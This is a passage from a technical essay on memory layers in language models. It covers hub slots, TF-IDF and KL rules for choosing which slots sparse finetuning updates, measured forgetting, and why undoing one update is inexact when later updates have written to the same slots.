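Word frequency may be a simpler explanation for many of these reads. A few words make up a large part of any text, so a slot that responds to a common word will be read often, even if its content is nothing special. Results from Lample and colleagues, who placed the same table of 262,144 slots at each of the six layers in turn, fit this explanation. At layer 1, where the hidden state still mostly reflects the word itself, the model read every slot, but the KL was 2.23. It fell to 0.68 at layer 5 and rose again to 1.08 at layer 6, just before the model predicts the next word. They don't attribute this pattern to word frequency; that is my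 interpretation.

Better evidence comes from another part of the model. To predict the next token, a language model takes the inner product of its final hidden state with a vector for each token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax. This is much like a memory read in which the vocabulary is the table. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) ran five language models on 50,000 short contexts from each of three text collections and counted how often each token was among the ten most likely continuations.

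The counts were extremely uneven. In every model and collection, at least one token was in the top ten for more than 10,000 of the contexts, or over a fifth of them. Tokens such as "the", "and", the comma and the line break had the highest counts. The counts for these tokens tended to rise with their frequency in the text, with a rank correlation of 0.63 or more.

The popular tokens also depended on the kind of text. For the model Pythia on Pile10k, a mixed collection, the correlation was 0.71 with token frequencies from that collection but only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books. If slots behave similarly, a traffic count from web text may miss slots that are busy in other kinds of text, such as medical notes. The choice of sample also mattered in the fact-learning experiments, where forgetting was worse when Lin and colleagues counted traffic on the training questions than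 on web text or the questions they used to test forgetting.

The popular tokens were also good guesses. Pythia was right 39% of the time when its top prediction was one of them and 28% of the time otherwise. In Pythia's published training checkpoints, the popular tokens were there from the start, but they matched word frequency more closely as training went on. The analogy with slots is limited, because training directly rewards a model for giving common tokens a high probability but has no such target for individual slots.

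### Hubs in high-dimensional space

Traffic can also be uneven because of geometry alone. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) listed the $k$ nearest neighbours of each point in a data set, then counted how many lists each point appeared in. The average count is always $k$, but when the data have many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, appear in a very large number of lists and many others appear in almost none.

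They drew 10,000 random points from a normal distribution, with $k = 5$, and measured the skewness of the counts, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. The skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

Unrelated inputs read the same slots because points in high dimensions all lie at similar distances from the centre, and small differences in that distance matter a great deal. In 100 dimensions, points drawn from a standard normal distribution lie about 10 units from the centre, give or take 0.7. A point at 10 units is about 14.1 units from a typical other point, but a point at 8.6 units is only about 13.2 away. The second point is closer than usual to nearly every other point, so it appears on far more nearest-neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, beyond some number of dimensions, this advantage grows with each added dimension.

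Real data showed the same pattern, somewhat more weakly. Across 50 data sets, the skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent directions the data vary in. The hubs tended to be near cluster centres.

These experiments compared points with one another, whereas a memory layer compares queries with keys. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) reports that the bias can also arise when the queries and the stored points come from different distributions, and recommends giving the stored points a smaller spread to reduce it. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes hubs in document search that turn up for many unrelated queries.

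That paper's claim that high-dimensional geometry generally produces hubs, whatever the distribution of the data, seems too strong. Radovanović and colleagues found no hubs when they compared normally distributed points by angle instead of distance. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a model's next-token probabilities avoid the crowding of distances that produces meaningless hubs, unless those probabilities become uniform. Their proof doesn't rule out hubs with other causes, such as common words.

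Memory layers compare queries with keys by inner product, which has its own way of producing hubs. Write a query as $q = \mu + r$, where $\mu$ is the average query and $r$ is what is particular to this input. The score of a key is then

$$k_i \cdot q = k_i \cdot \mu + k_i \cdot r$$

The term $k_i \cdot \mu$ doesn't depend on the input, so it raises the score of a key that lines up with the average query $\mu$ for every input. Take two unrelated inputs with queries $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, and three keys $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The key $(1, 0)$ scores 3 for both inputs, more than either other key, so both inputs select it. If we subtract the average query $(3, 0)$, the queries become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and each selects a different key.

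Batch normalisation makes this subtraction, and it raised usage of the largest table from 25.8% to 80.3%. I think this is the best evidence that geometry matters in a memory layer, but it isn't conclusive, because normalisation also rescales the queries, and Lample and colleagues did not test the two effects separately. Their explanation is that the keys start out spread fairly evenly and normalised queries cover more of them.

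### Popular half-keys

With product keys, a half-key that scores well on many inputs raises the score of every slot that contains it. In a table of a million slots, 1,024 slots share each half-key.

Uneven selection in each of the two lists combines to make reads of the whole table even more uneven. Suppose each list has 1,000 half-keys, with half of all selections spread evenly over 100 of them and the other half spread evenly over the remaining 900. The effective size of each list is then 360. If a token's selections in the two lists are independent, the effective size of the whole table is 360 × 360, or about 130,000 out of a million slots, and a quarter of all reads fall on 10,000 slots.

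Product keys did better than ordinary keys in the one direct comparison, although this worry is plausible. Lample and colleagues trained tables in which every slot had its own complete key. With 16,384 slots, the model used 19.6% of them, compared with 100% for product keys, and the KL was 2.04 instead of 0.56. With 147,456 slots, it used 10.1%, compared with 99.6% for product keys.

The likely reason is that a key is updated only when a token selects it. An ordinary key that starts in a bad position may never be selected and so never improve, while a half-key is updated whenever a token selects any of its many slots. The figures are totals for whole tables, so they don't show whether the busy slots were concentrated on a few popular half-keys.

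The heads also share their values, so one head may select a slot for one kind of input while another selects it for a different kind. Berges and colleagues also share one table among three layers, so heads at up to three depths can read the same slot.

They also tried adding random slots to each read during training to make the selection less biased. They dropped the idea because the gains were small and inconsistent and training was slower. Another variant added one fixed slot to every read, so every token would have read that slot regardless of the text.

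### Common phrases and hash collisions

Hashed n-gram tables have no keys, so they can't have hubs or popular half-keys. Two texts read the same row only if they share a phrase of two or three tokens or if two of their phrases hash to the same row.

Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, trained the table of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on seven tasks in turn, each of which taught the model to inflect words in a different language, including Northern Sami and Amharic. Each task used between 51,018 and 149,809 rows, and all seven together used 666,747 rows, or 0.21% of the table. Every task after the first shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with the tasks before it.

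Wu names both shared phrases and collisions as causes but doesn't count them separately. As a rough estimate, if the hash functions spread phrases evenly over the 320 million rows, even the largest task would collide with all the others on only about 310 rows by chance (149,809 × 666,747 / 320 million). That is less than a quarter of the smallest overlap he found, so most of the overlap must come from phrases the tasks have in common. Each phrase takes up eight rows, so the shared phrases would number between about 100 and 600.

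Many of the shared slots belong to the chat template, the fixed text around every question and answer. The seven languages have little vocabulary in common, but the model reads the template rows on every training example, including at the last token before the answer begins. These rows are a tiny part of the table but among the most heavily used. The share of rows two tasks have in common can therefore be a poor guide to how much they affect each other.

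Collisions between an update and what the model learned in pretraining may matter more. Suppose the 16 hash functions each address an equal part of the table, about 20 million rows, and pretraining contained 200 million different three-token phrases. Each row in a part used for such phrases would then be shared by ten of them on average. Most would be rare, so the row would still be used rarely. But each rare new phrase in an update has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of sharing at least one of its eight rows with one of the 1,000 most common phrases of the same length. An update with thousands of new phrases would probably include a few such cases.

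## Can new knowledge be kept out of the shared slots?

The model reads between 1,000 and 100,000 different slots for a single training batch, but training doesn't have to change all of them. The developer can write the new knowledge only into slots that the model doesn't also read for ordinary text. Lin and colleagues choose the slots with a score taken from document search, and two later papers compared that score with an alternative on a smaller model.

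### The TF-IDF score

Document search needs a way to find the words that set one document apart. A word is a good marker if it occurs often in this document and rarely in others. The TF-IDF score (term frequency times inverse document frequency) combines the two. Lin and colleagues treat the training batch as the document and the slots as its words. The score of slot $i$ is

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \ln\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1}$$

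where $c(i)$ is the number of times the batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of background batches of ordinary text, and $n(i)$ is the number of those batches that read the slot at least once. The first factor is the slot's share of all the reads in the training batch. Its denominator is the same for every slot, so only $c(i)$ matters for the ranking within one batch.

The second factor lowers the score of slots that ordinary text reads. With 1,000 background batches, it is $\ln(1001/1001) = 0$ for a slot that every batch reads, about 0.69 for one that 500 batches read, 4.5 for 10 batches and 6.9 for none. The method then trains the $t$ slots with the highest scores. Here is how four slots might compare:

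| Slot | Reads in the new batch | Background batches that read it | Second factor | Reads × second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 500 | 0.692 | 692 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 6.909 | 691 |
| D | 150 | 10 | 4.511 | 677 |

If $t$ were 2, ranking by reads alone would choose slots A and B, while TF-IDF would choose B and C, leaving A, the busiest, unchanged. Slot B ranks first under TF-IDF even though half of all ordinary batches read it, because the new text reads it ten times as often as slot C. The score therefore discourages changes to shared slots without ruling them out. There is also no minimum score for choosing a slot, so training changes $t$ slots at every step, even if every slot the batch reads is busy.

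Larger background batches make the score stricter. By the earlier estimates for a table of a million slots, batches of 64 sequences of 64 tokens give an average slot a factor of 0.89 and a slot with ten times the average traffic a factor of 0.005. The new text would have to read the busier slot about 180 times as often as the average one to rank them equally, which almost excludes the busier slot from updates. With sequences of 512 tokens, even the average slot has a factor of only 0.015, and training would favour the slots that ordinary text seldom reads. A stricter score therefore leaves fewer slots for all the updates to share.

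### Learning facts and documents

Lin and colleagues tested the method on their 1.3-billion-parameter model in two settings. The first was the fact training described earlier, with 1,000 facts from the TriviaQA question set and 500 trainable slots per step. They put each paraphrase in its own sequence and filled the rest with padding, because a model can copy a sentence it has already seen in the same sequence. They also excluded the slots the model reads on padding, which would otherwise have had high counts in every batch.

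Sparse updates were compared with full finetuning and LoRA, both applied to an ordinary model with the same pretraining data. Forgetting was measured on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions that wasn't part of the training, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of an answer match the reference. When the methods had learned the new facts equally well, F1 had fallen by 89% with full finetuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. With a smaller learning rate, sparse updates preserved more of the old knowledge and still matched or beat the other methods on the new facts.

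The second setting was training on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia pages that answer 100 questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Each batch contained different synthetic texts about one passage. Sparse updates could train 10,000 slots per step because a passage contains more information than a trivia fact. Full finetuning and LoRA did much better here than on single facts, probably because the texts were more varied. They scored the same as sparse updates on the target questions but still forgot more.

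The comparison has two weaknesses. The model with a memory layer is a different model from the one without, and it started at a higher score. Each method also used the optimiser that suited it best, which was AdamW for the baselines and plain gradient descent for the sparse updates. The sparse method still forgot less when all the methods used AdamW.

Neither weakness seems large enough to explain the gap between 11% and 71%. Lin and colleagues also varied the settings of all three methods, including the number of trainable slots, which ranged from 25 to 1,000. They plotted learning on TriviaQA against performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The sparse runs gave the best trade-offs between the two. In most methods, settings that let the model learn more also made it forget more.

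### How much does the choice of slots matter?

Those results compare a sparse method with dense ones, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from avoiding shared slots. For that, Lin and colleagues varied the selection rule within the memory model:

- Training every slot that the batch read gave about the same learning as training the top 500 by TF-IDF, with more forgetting.
- Training the top 500 by raw read counts also gave about the same learning, with the extra forgetting mentioned earlier.
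- With only 50 slots per step, raw counts did worse on the new facts as well.

The 50 most-read slots may be almost all general ones, which are a poor place to store a single fact, but the 500 most-read include some that are specific to that fact.

They also tried NaturalQuestions, the questions they used to test forgetting, as the background text. It worked about as well as web text, although one might expect it to work better. They suggest that the formula explains why. The second factor falls sharply only for slots that many batches read. If a slot holds the answer to a single question, perhaps only one of 1,000 background batches reads it. Its factor is then $\ln(1001/2) \approx 6.2$, compared with 6.9 for a slot that no batch reads. TF-IDF therefore protects what many texts have in common but does very little to protect a rare fact.

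Counting slot use on the TriviaQA questions led to more forgetting because slots that matter for other subjects no longer counted as busy. The model also retained slightly fewer of the new facts.

### How many slots does one fact need?

Lin and colleagues define a fact's core set as the slots that its question shares with all its training paraphrases, usually 100 to 500 slots. As with the Vienna fact, the model could usually answer correctly when far fewer slots were trainable in each batch.

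| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trainable slots needed |
|---|---|---|
| Length of swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin's ban | 477 | 25 |
| Name of the cat in *Rising Damp* | 169 | 25 |
| First US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

TF-IDF chooses slots without access to the question, yet the model tended to read those slots at the same positions in a sentence as the core set. This is a visual comparison on a few examples, so it supports the idea that TF-IDF finds the right slots but doesn't measure how often it does.

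A core set still includes shared slots. If the model reads a certain slot for nearly every English sentence, it also reads that slot for all the paraphrases and the question, so the slot belongs to the core set of almost every fact. This may partly explain why 25 slots can be enough when the core set contains 477. Developers could better estimate how much room a fact has outside the shared slots by removing from its core set the slots that the model often reads for ordinary text.

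The number of trainable slots per fact also determines how much of the table changes as the model learns more facts. If 25 slots per fact were enough, 1,000 facts would change at most 2.5% of the table, compared with up to half at 500 slots per fact. A fixed number has to be large enough for the hardest fact, so easier facts change more slots than necessary. Lin and colleagues mention choosing the number separately for each input as future work.

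### The KL rule

A research group at the University of Michigan has tried the method on Qwen-2.5-0.5B in two papers from 2026. The papers have the same four authors, so they are not independent of each other. Both compare TF-IDF with a rule based on KL divergence, which scores a slot by

$$p(i)\,\ln\frac{p(i)}{p_{\text{bg}}(i)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the slot's share of the reads in the new batch and $p_{\text{bg}}(i)$ is its share in ordinary text. (A tiny constant in the code prevents division by zero.) A slot that the new text reads no more than usual scores zero or less.

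The papers calculate the background share differently. Goyal and colleagues use the number of background batches that read the slot, $p_{\text{bg}}(i) = (n(i)+1)/D$, where $D$ is the sum of $n(j)+1$ over all slots. Their score then splits into two parts:

$$p(i)\,\ln\frac{|B|+1}{n(i)+1} \;+\; p(i)\,\ln\frac{p(i)\,D}{|B|+1}$$

The first part is exactly the TF-IDF score. The second part doesn't depend on how often ordinary text reads the slot, and for heavily read slots it grows faster than the read share. With the same background counts, this KL rule is TF-IDF with extra weight on the slots that the new batch reads most.

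Gupta and colleagues instead count every background read, which separates busy slots from extremely busy ones, as batch counts can't. But their KL rule can still choose very busy slots. Suppose one slot in a table of a million gets 0.05% of ordinary reads, 500 times the average, and 0.1% of reads from the new text. Its score is $0.001 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.0007$. A slot with average traffic that gets 0.001% of the new reads, ten times its usual share, scores only 0.00002, so the KL rule ranks the busy slot higher. TF-IDF, with 1,000 background batches of 64 sequences of 64 tokens, would give the busy slot a score of zero and rank the other one higher.

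Goyal and colleagues report their results only as graphs and descriptions. When the model learned TriviaQA, plain TF-IDF preserved performance on NaturalQuestions better than the KL rule did. When it learned SimpleQA, the KL rule made training more stable. They attribute the first result to a conflict with a "KL constraint" that keeps the model near the background distribution, but their rule has no such constraint. It only selects slots, preferring those whose use differs from the background. They also name TriviaQA as the training task in one place and HellaSwag in another, so these results are weak evidence.

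### Medical exam questions

In the second paper, Gupta and colleagues trained on 60,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam with four answer options per question, and tested on 1,000 others. They measured forgetting by accuracy on TriviaQA and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The table shows the versions that kept the original dense layers and added the memory layers on top. In some of them, the scale of the memory's output was also trainable.

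| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Sparse, KL | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Sparse, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Sparse, KL, trainable scale | 37.8% | 13.14 | 22.3% |
| Sparse, TF-IDF, trainable scale | 36.9% | 13.46 | 24.5% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

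The best low-forgetting version gained 2.5 percentage points on the medical questions, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full finetuning. It lost 0.4 points on TriviaQA, where LoRA lost 6.3 and full finetuning lost 9.3.

The sparse method forgot less but also learned less, whereas in Lin and colleagues' experiments it learned at least as much. The plain TF-IDF version gained only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs, and a model that learns so little would be expected to forget little. The KL version with a trainable scale gained 3.4 points, and its TriviaQA score fell by 3.3.

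TF-IDF kept more TriviaQA accuracy than KL in all three arrangements, although in one of them the difference was tiny. KL kept WikiText perplexity lower in the two arrangements shown here, but not in the third, where the memory layers replaced the dense ones. Gupta and colleagues suggest that KL keeps choosing the slots that a batch reads most heavily, so training changes the same slots repeatedly, and that this may disrupt facts stored there. They don't report which slots either rule chose, so this is a conjecture. The formula supports the idea that KL favors heavily read slots, at least in the version in Goyal and colleagues' paper, but neither paper shows that those slots hold the lost facts.

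Both rules must have reused slots heavily. With 16 questions per batch, three passes over the training data take 11,250 steps. Each step changed 512 of the 16,384 slots in a layer, so each slot was chosen about 350 times on average. Whatever the rule, a table this small can't keep new knowledge in slots of its own over such a long run.

Most of the pretrained knowledge was also outside the memory layers. Those layers were new and had learned from only 50,000 assistant responses before the medical training, while the original dense layers stayed in place. In Lin and colleagues' model, the memory layer was present throughout pretraining and could hold facts that an update might overwrite. The MedMCQA experiment mainly tests whether changed slots disturb unrelated inputs, and Gupta and colleagues note that they did not separate any such disturbance from the effects of adding the memory layers.

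### Phrases that many texts share

In a hashed n-gram table, a developer can estimate the traffic on each row from the frequency of the phrase. *EngramEdit* uses these frequencies as a graded penalty in place of a cut-off. For each new fact, it first finds the change $\delta$ in the memory's output that makes the model give the new answer. It then looks for row changes $u_j$ that add up to roughly $\delta$ for each wording of the fact, while keeping the penalty small:

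$$\min_{u}\; \sum_{p}\Big\|\sum_{j \in R_p} u_j - \delta_p\Big\|^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \|u_j\|^2$$

Here $p$ runs over the wordings, and $R_p$ is the set of rows the model reads for wording $p$. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for shorter and more frequent phrases.

Suppose a single wording reads two rows, one for the common phrase "of Alex" and one for the rarer "employer of Alex", with penalties of 0.04 and 0.01. The solution puts about 20% of the required change in the common row and 79% in the rarer one, so the common row still changes.

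The experiments suggest that where the method writes matters more than the penalty. After 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts, accuracy on unrelated queries was:

- 86.8% before any editing
- 85.2% with the full method
- 85.2% with ordinary finetuning of only the rows that the last token of the subject's name reads
- 66.6% with ordinary finetuning of the rows that all tokens of the prompt read

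The last method changes rows for every phrase in the sentence, including common ones, and loses about 20 points. Changing only the rows for the name avoids almost all of that damage without any penalty, but it worked for only 59.1% of new paraphrases, compared with 97.0% for the full method. Removing the penalty lowered the average of the three scores (edited prompts, paraphrases and unrelated queries) by only half a point on CounterFact and 0.7 points on a second benchmark. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated queries occurred when the query read a changed row, so the remaining damage still comes mostly from sharing rows.

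Wu tests what happens when a developer bars writes to the busiest rows. In Delta N-gram, a small trained network writes to the patch, and its design does not penalise frequent phrases. Over a long series of writes, eight rows for two-token pieces of the fixed formatting around each example grew to between 4.4 and 11.7 times the size of their pretrained values. Clearing the patch on these eight rows removed over 98% of the drift on mathematical inputs, measured at the layer where the table feeds into the model. For the simpler of Wu's two writers, clearing a row at the end gives the same table as never having written to it.

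The eight rows that caused nearly all the disturbance also contained the patch's improvement to the model's predictions on those inputs, so clearing them removed the improvement too. A rule that kept all writes out of shared rows would have prevented both the disturbance and the improvement.

### Slots that earlier updates have filled

The TF-IDF score protects what the model knew before its release but not what it has learned since, which matters for rollback. Lin and colleagues compute the background counts once, on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining, and store them with the model. A slot that no background batch reads has a factor of 6.9, and the factor is still 6.9 after an update stores a fact there. A later update whose text reads the slot heavily will therefore rank it near the top and write over the fact.

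Protecting the original model and protecting earlier updates are separate problems in other methods too. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way to write updates into a limited space without changing the released model file. After four tasks of 500 facts each, the file still passed its check, but the model retained only 31% of its recall on the first task. The method doesn't use slots, and all four tasks came from the same generator and shared a template and vocabulary, so this figure can't be used to estimate how much a memory layer would retain.

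The obvious remedy is to count earlier updates as well, but each would need extra weight to have much effect. A developer who keeps a log for rollbacks already has the list of changed slots. If each update were added to the 1,000 background batches as just one more batch, a slot that one earlier update used would have a factor of $\ln(1002/2) \approx 6.2$ instead of 6.9. Rare pretrained facts are unprotected for the same reason. If one update instead counted as 500 background reads in the denominator, the factor would drop to 0.69, and the later text would have to read the slot ten times as often as an empty one to choose it.

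The KL rule with full read counts responds more strongly when the background includes an earlier update. Suppose that update read a slot 1,000 times, ordinary text never reads the slot, and the background consists of 1,000 batches with 524,288 reads each. If a later batch also reads the slot 1,000 times, including the earlier update reduces the logarithm in the slot's score from 13.8 to 6.9, which halves the score. However, it also adds reads to slots that the update never changed.

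None of the experiments above tests these options. The closest is Lin and colleagues' experiment that counted traffic on the TriviaQA questions, because it lowers the score of slots that many of the facts share. But they used those counts instead of the web text, so the result doesn't show the effect of using both.

Wu's writer counts the blocks of text already written to each row. A gate between 0 and 1 sets how far the row's old value moves towards the new one, based on inputs that include this count, the current patch, and the difference between the two values. Across a chain of seven tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 0.26 or 0.52 points, depending on the writer, compared with 7.29 for Wu's earlier method, which trained the table by gradient descent. However, the model learned little in the first place, recalling only 23–25% of the examples written to the table. The test also doesn't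 separate the effect of the count from that of the other inputs.

A developer could also forbid any change to a slot that an earlier update has used. The table would still have enough slots for the fact experiment, but the document experiment uses 10,000 slots per step, so a table of a million slots could run out after 100 of the 1,824 passages. The ban would also make related facts harder to learn, since two facts about the same person are likely to need some of the same slots.

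Even if all new knowledge were kept out of the shared slots, we still couldn't remove an older update exactly, because the model would read the slots that update filled when training on later text.

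## What if later updates have changed the same slots?

If no later update has changed a slot, restoring its old value and subtracting the removed update's change give the same value. If a later update has changed the slot, the two operations give different values, and usually neither matches the slot's value in the counterfactual model.

### One slot, two updates

Suppose a slot holds a single number, 1.0. Update A moves it to 1.6. Update B then moves it halfway to 2.2, which gives 1.9. Without A, update B would have started from 1.0 and moved halfway to 2.2, giving 1.6. So the right value after undoing A is 1.6.

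| What the developer does | Value of the slot | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.9 | +0.3 |
| Restore the value from before A | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Subtract A's change | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.6 |
| Restore, then run B again | 1.6 | 0 |

Restoring the slot's old value erases B's step. Subtracting A's step keeps B's step of 0.3, but that step was small only because A had already moved the slot halfway to 2.2. Starting from 1.0, B would have moved the slot by 0.6, to 1.6. Subtracting leaves it at 1.3 and doing nothing leaves it at 1.9, so both miss the right value by 0.3.

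Subtraction gets worse as more updates write to the slot. Suppose each later update moves the value a fraction $\eta$ of the way to some target of its own. After $n$ of them, the part of A's change $\delta$ that is left in the slot is

$$(1-\eta)^n\,\delta$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and five later updates, only about 0.02 of A's 0.6 remains. Subtracting the full 0.6 would make the slot 0.58 too low, while it would be only 0.02 too high if left alone.

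The developer can't work out which case applies from the log of old values, because it contains 1.0, 1.6 and 1.9 whatever rule B followed. If B would have added 0.3 from any starting point, the right value is 1.3 and subtraction is exact. If B would have trained the slot to 1.9 from any starting point, the right value is 1.9 and the slot needs no change. Gradient descent often behaves like the half-way rule, because the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves, but the fraction varies between slots and steps. To find it, the developer needs B's training text as well as the log.

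### How often do updates overlap?

Lin and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues don't report how many slots their updates had in common, but their settings allow an estimate. The last two columns below are calculated from those settings, assuming that every training step picks its slots at random from the whole memory table.

| Run | Steps | Slots written per step | Slots in the table | Average writes per slot | Share of one step's slots that another step also writes |
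|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, Lin and colleagues | 1,000 | 500 | 1 million | 0.5 | 39% |
| The same facts with 25 slots each | 1,000 | 25 | 1 million | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| Documents, Lin and colleagues | 1,824 | 10,000 | 1 million | 18 | almost 100% |
| Medical questions, Gupta and colleagues | 11,250 | 512 | 16,384 per layer | about 350 | almost 100% |

Only later writes interfere with a rollback. For a fact from a random place in the sequence, later updates would have written to about 21% of its slots again by the end.

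In the fact run, two facts share a quarter of a slot on average, so any given pair has about a 22% chance of sharing at least one. The first fact would share slots with about 221 of the 999 later ones. If the developer restored the first fact's slots, each of those 221 facts would usually lose only one of its 500 slots, which may do little harm. The harm would grow as the developer removed more facts.

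In the document run, by contrast, any two passages share about 100 slots, which is 1% of what each of them writes. After 69 later passages, half of an update's slots have been written again, and after 459, 99% have. A developer could undo a recent passage fairly cleanly, but restoring the first passage's slots would erase part of what the model learned from every later passage.

The half-life for the medical questions is 22 steps. The log also has no separate entry for each question, because each step trained on 16 questions at once and made one combined change to each slot. Gupta and colleagues used AdamW, whose momentum carries some of what the model learned in earlier steps into the logged change for each step.

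Real updates don't choose slots at random, and uneven writing would push the overlap in the fact run above 39%. For instance, if all the writes fell evenly on 200,000 of the million slots, 92% of a fact's slots would also be written by some other fact.

### Seven tasks in one table

Wu's comparison of n-gram memory with LoRA shows what overlapping updates do to a large model. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, learned the seven inflection tasks in the same order under three methods:

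- Training only the rows of the n-gram table that the current task reads, with every other weight frozen.
- Training one LoRA adapter on all seven tasks in turn, called shared LoRA.
- Training a fresh LoRA adapter for each task and adding it to the backbone before the next task begins, called merged LoRA.

The model saw each task's 5,000 examples once, in 125 steps of 40. The methods had the same data but different numbers of trainable weights. A full LoRA adapter had 2.79 billion, of which any single token used 80 million, while a task's table rows held about 16 million.

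After each task, Wu ran the model on fixed inputs and recorded the final hidden state. Drift is the size of the change in this vector relative to its original size:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_x \lVert h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2}}$$

where $x$ runs over the test inputs and $h(x)$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A drift of 100% means that the change is as large as the vector itself.

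Wu measured how much the updates disturbed the original model using 128 mathematics problems and 64 programming problems unrelated to the learned tasks. To measure how much later tasks disturbed earlier ones, Wu compared the final model with the model just after it learned each task, using 64 test questions from that task.

| Measure | Table rows only | Merged LoRA | Shared LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
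| Drift on mathematics after one task | 25% | 45% | 46% |
| Drift on mathematics after seven tasks | 26% | 64% | 97% |
| Drift on code after seven tasks | 15% | 35% | 39% |
| Drift on the learned tasks' own questions | 39% | 30% | 38% |
| Rise in prediction error on the learned tasks | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on all seven tasks at the end | 56.9% | 69.0% | 65.8% |

On general inputs, the table did far better than either kind of LoRA. Its drift on mathematics reached 25% after the first task and stayed between 21% and 26% for the other six. Shared LoRA's drift kept growing for most of the sequence, and merged LoRA's peaked at 76% after the fifth task.

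On the learned tasks, the table did no better than shared LoRA. Drift on the tasks' own questions was as large, and the prediction error (the average negative log probability of the right answer) rose by as much. The more drift there was on a task's questions, the more its error tended to rise (rank correlation 0.85 across the 18 combinations of task and method). A developer who checks only general benchmarks after an update would miss this forgetting.

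With the table, each task also changed the model's hidden states on mathematics inputs, and the next task largely reversed the change. If the seven changes had been unrelated, the final squared drift from the original model would have been about equal to the sum of the squared changes. It was 15% of that sum for the table, 41% for merged LoRA and 56% for shared LoRA.

The half-way rule would produce this level drift if several tasks kept pulling the same rows towards different targets, because the values would move back and forth among the targets without going far. Wu didn't track individual rows in this experiment, so the match is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, the limited drift helps preserve the original model, but a rollback would work badly. Little of an early task's change would be left in the rows it shared with other tasks, so subtracting the logged change would push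 those rows well past the right value.

Drift doesn't always make a model worse. Merged LoRA changed the hidden states a lot, yet the model solved 94 of the 128 mathematics problems afterwards, up from 71 before any training. It solved 32 after shared LoRA and 68 with the table. Wu found that most of these swings coincided with changes in how many answers a program could parse, so they reflect the format of the answers more than mathematical skill.

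The table also learned less. After training on Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test questions right, while the LoRA versions got 31 or 32. It still got 13 right after all seven tasks, but it had little to forget. According to Wu's more exact account, when the output layer is frozen, a correct token loses its top rank only if the hidden state moves far enough in the direction that favours a rival token to erase the correct token's lead. A poorly learned answer often had no lead to begin with.

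These numbers come from one task order and one random seed. A separate run added a new lookup table, which started at zero, to Llama-3-8B, a model with no built-in memory. Drift on mathematics was only 5%, compared with 39% for merged LoRA and 69% for shared LoRA, but error on the learned tasks still rose by 0.69, more than the 0.46 rise with merged LoRA.

Wu writes that changed rows can be "rolled back" without touching the backbone, which is true when restoring an earlier version of the whole table. The study included no test of removing one task while keeping the others. If a developer removed Armenian, the third task, by restoring its rows, those that only Armenian changed would return exactly to their old values. But the few rows that tasks shared include the heavily used chat-template rows, and restoring those would leave the four later tasks with template rows they had not been trained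 on.

### Inputs that read no changed row

Wu also proves that some inputs are unaffected by an update. If none of the rows that the model reads for an input have changed, the model's output on that input is exactly the same as before. The argument goes through the model from bottom to top:

1. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the model looks up the same rows as before.
2. Nothing below the table's layer has changed, so the hidden state that enters the gate is the same.
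3. The gate, the projections and the convolution are frozen, and the rows hold their old values, so the table's output is the same.
4. Every layer above is frozen and receives the same input as before, so it produces the same output.

The condition covers every token of the text so far because attention passes information forward, so one changed row used near the start of a prompt can alter everything after it. The measurements are consistent with the proof to the extent that they can test it. The table is at the second layer, and drift at the first layer was exactly zero for the table, compared with 7% to 13% for the two kinds of LoRA.

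For a layer with learned keys, the same reasoning works if the keys and the backbone are frozen. The query then depends only on weights that haven't changed, so the model selects the same slots. If a model has memory layers at several depths, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, it must not read a changed slot in any of them. Reading even one in a low layer alters the hidden state, which can change the slots the model selects in higher layers.

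Rolling back an update by restoring its slots can therefore affect only inputs that read at least one of those slots. This guarantee is strong, but it covers fewer inputs than the size of the update suggests. The seven tasks changed 0.21% of the rows in the table. A 200-token prompt makes 3,200 reads, so if reads were spread evenly across the table, it would read about seven changed rows, and the chance of reading none would be about 1 in 800. Even a 20-token prompt would have a nearly 50% chance of reading at least one.

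The proof also implies that the general inputs in Wu's test must have read changed rows, since their hidden states drifted by 15% to 26%. The median drift on mathematics problems was 13%, but the top 5% drifted by more than 58%. On questions from the learned tasks, the hidden states drifted soon after the model read the table. By the ninth layer they had drifted by 31%, compared with 4% for the general inputs.

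### Facts that share adapter columns

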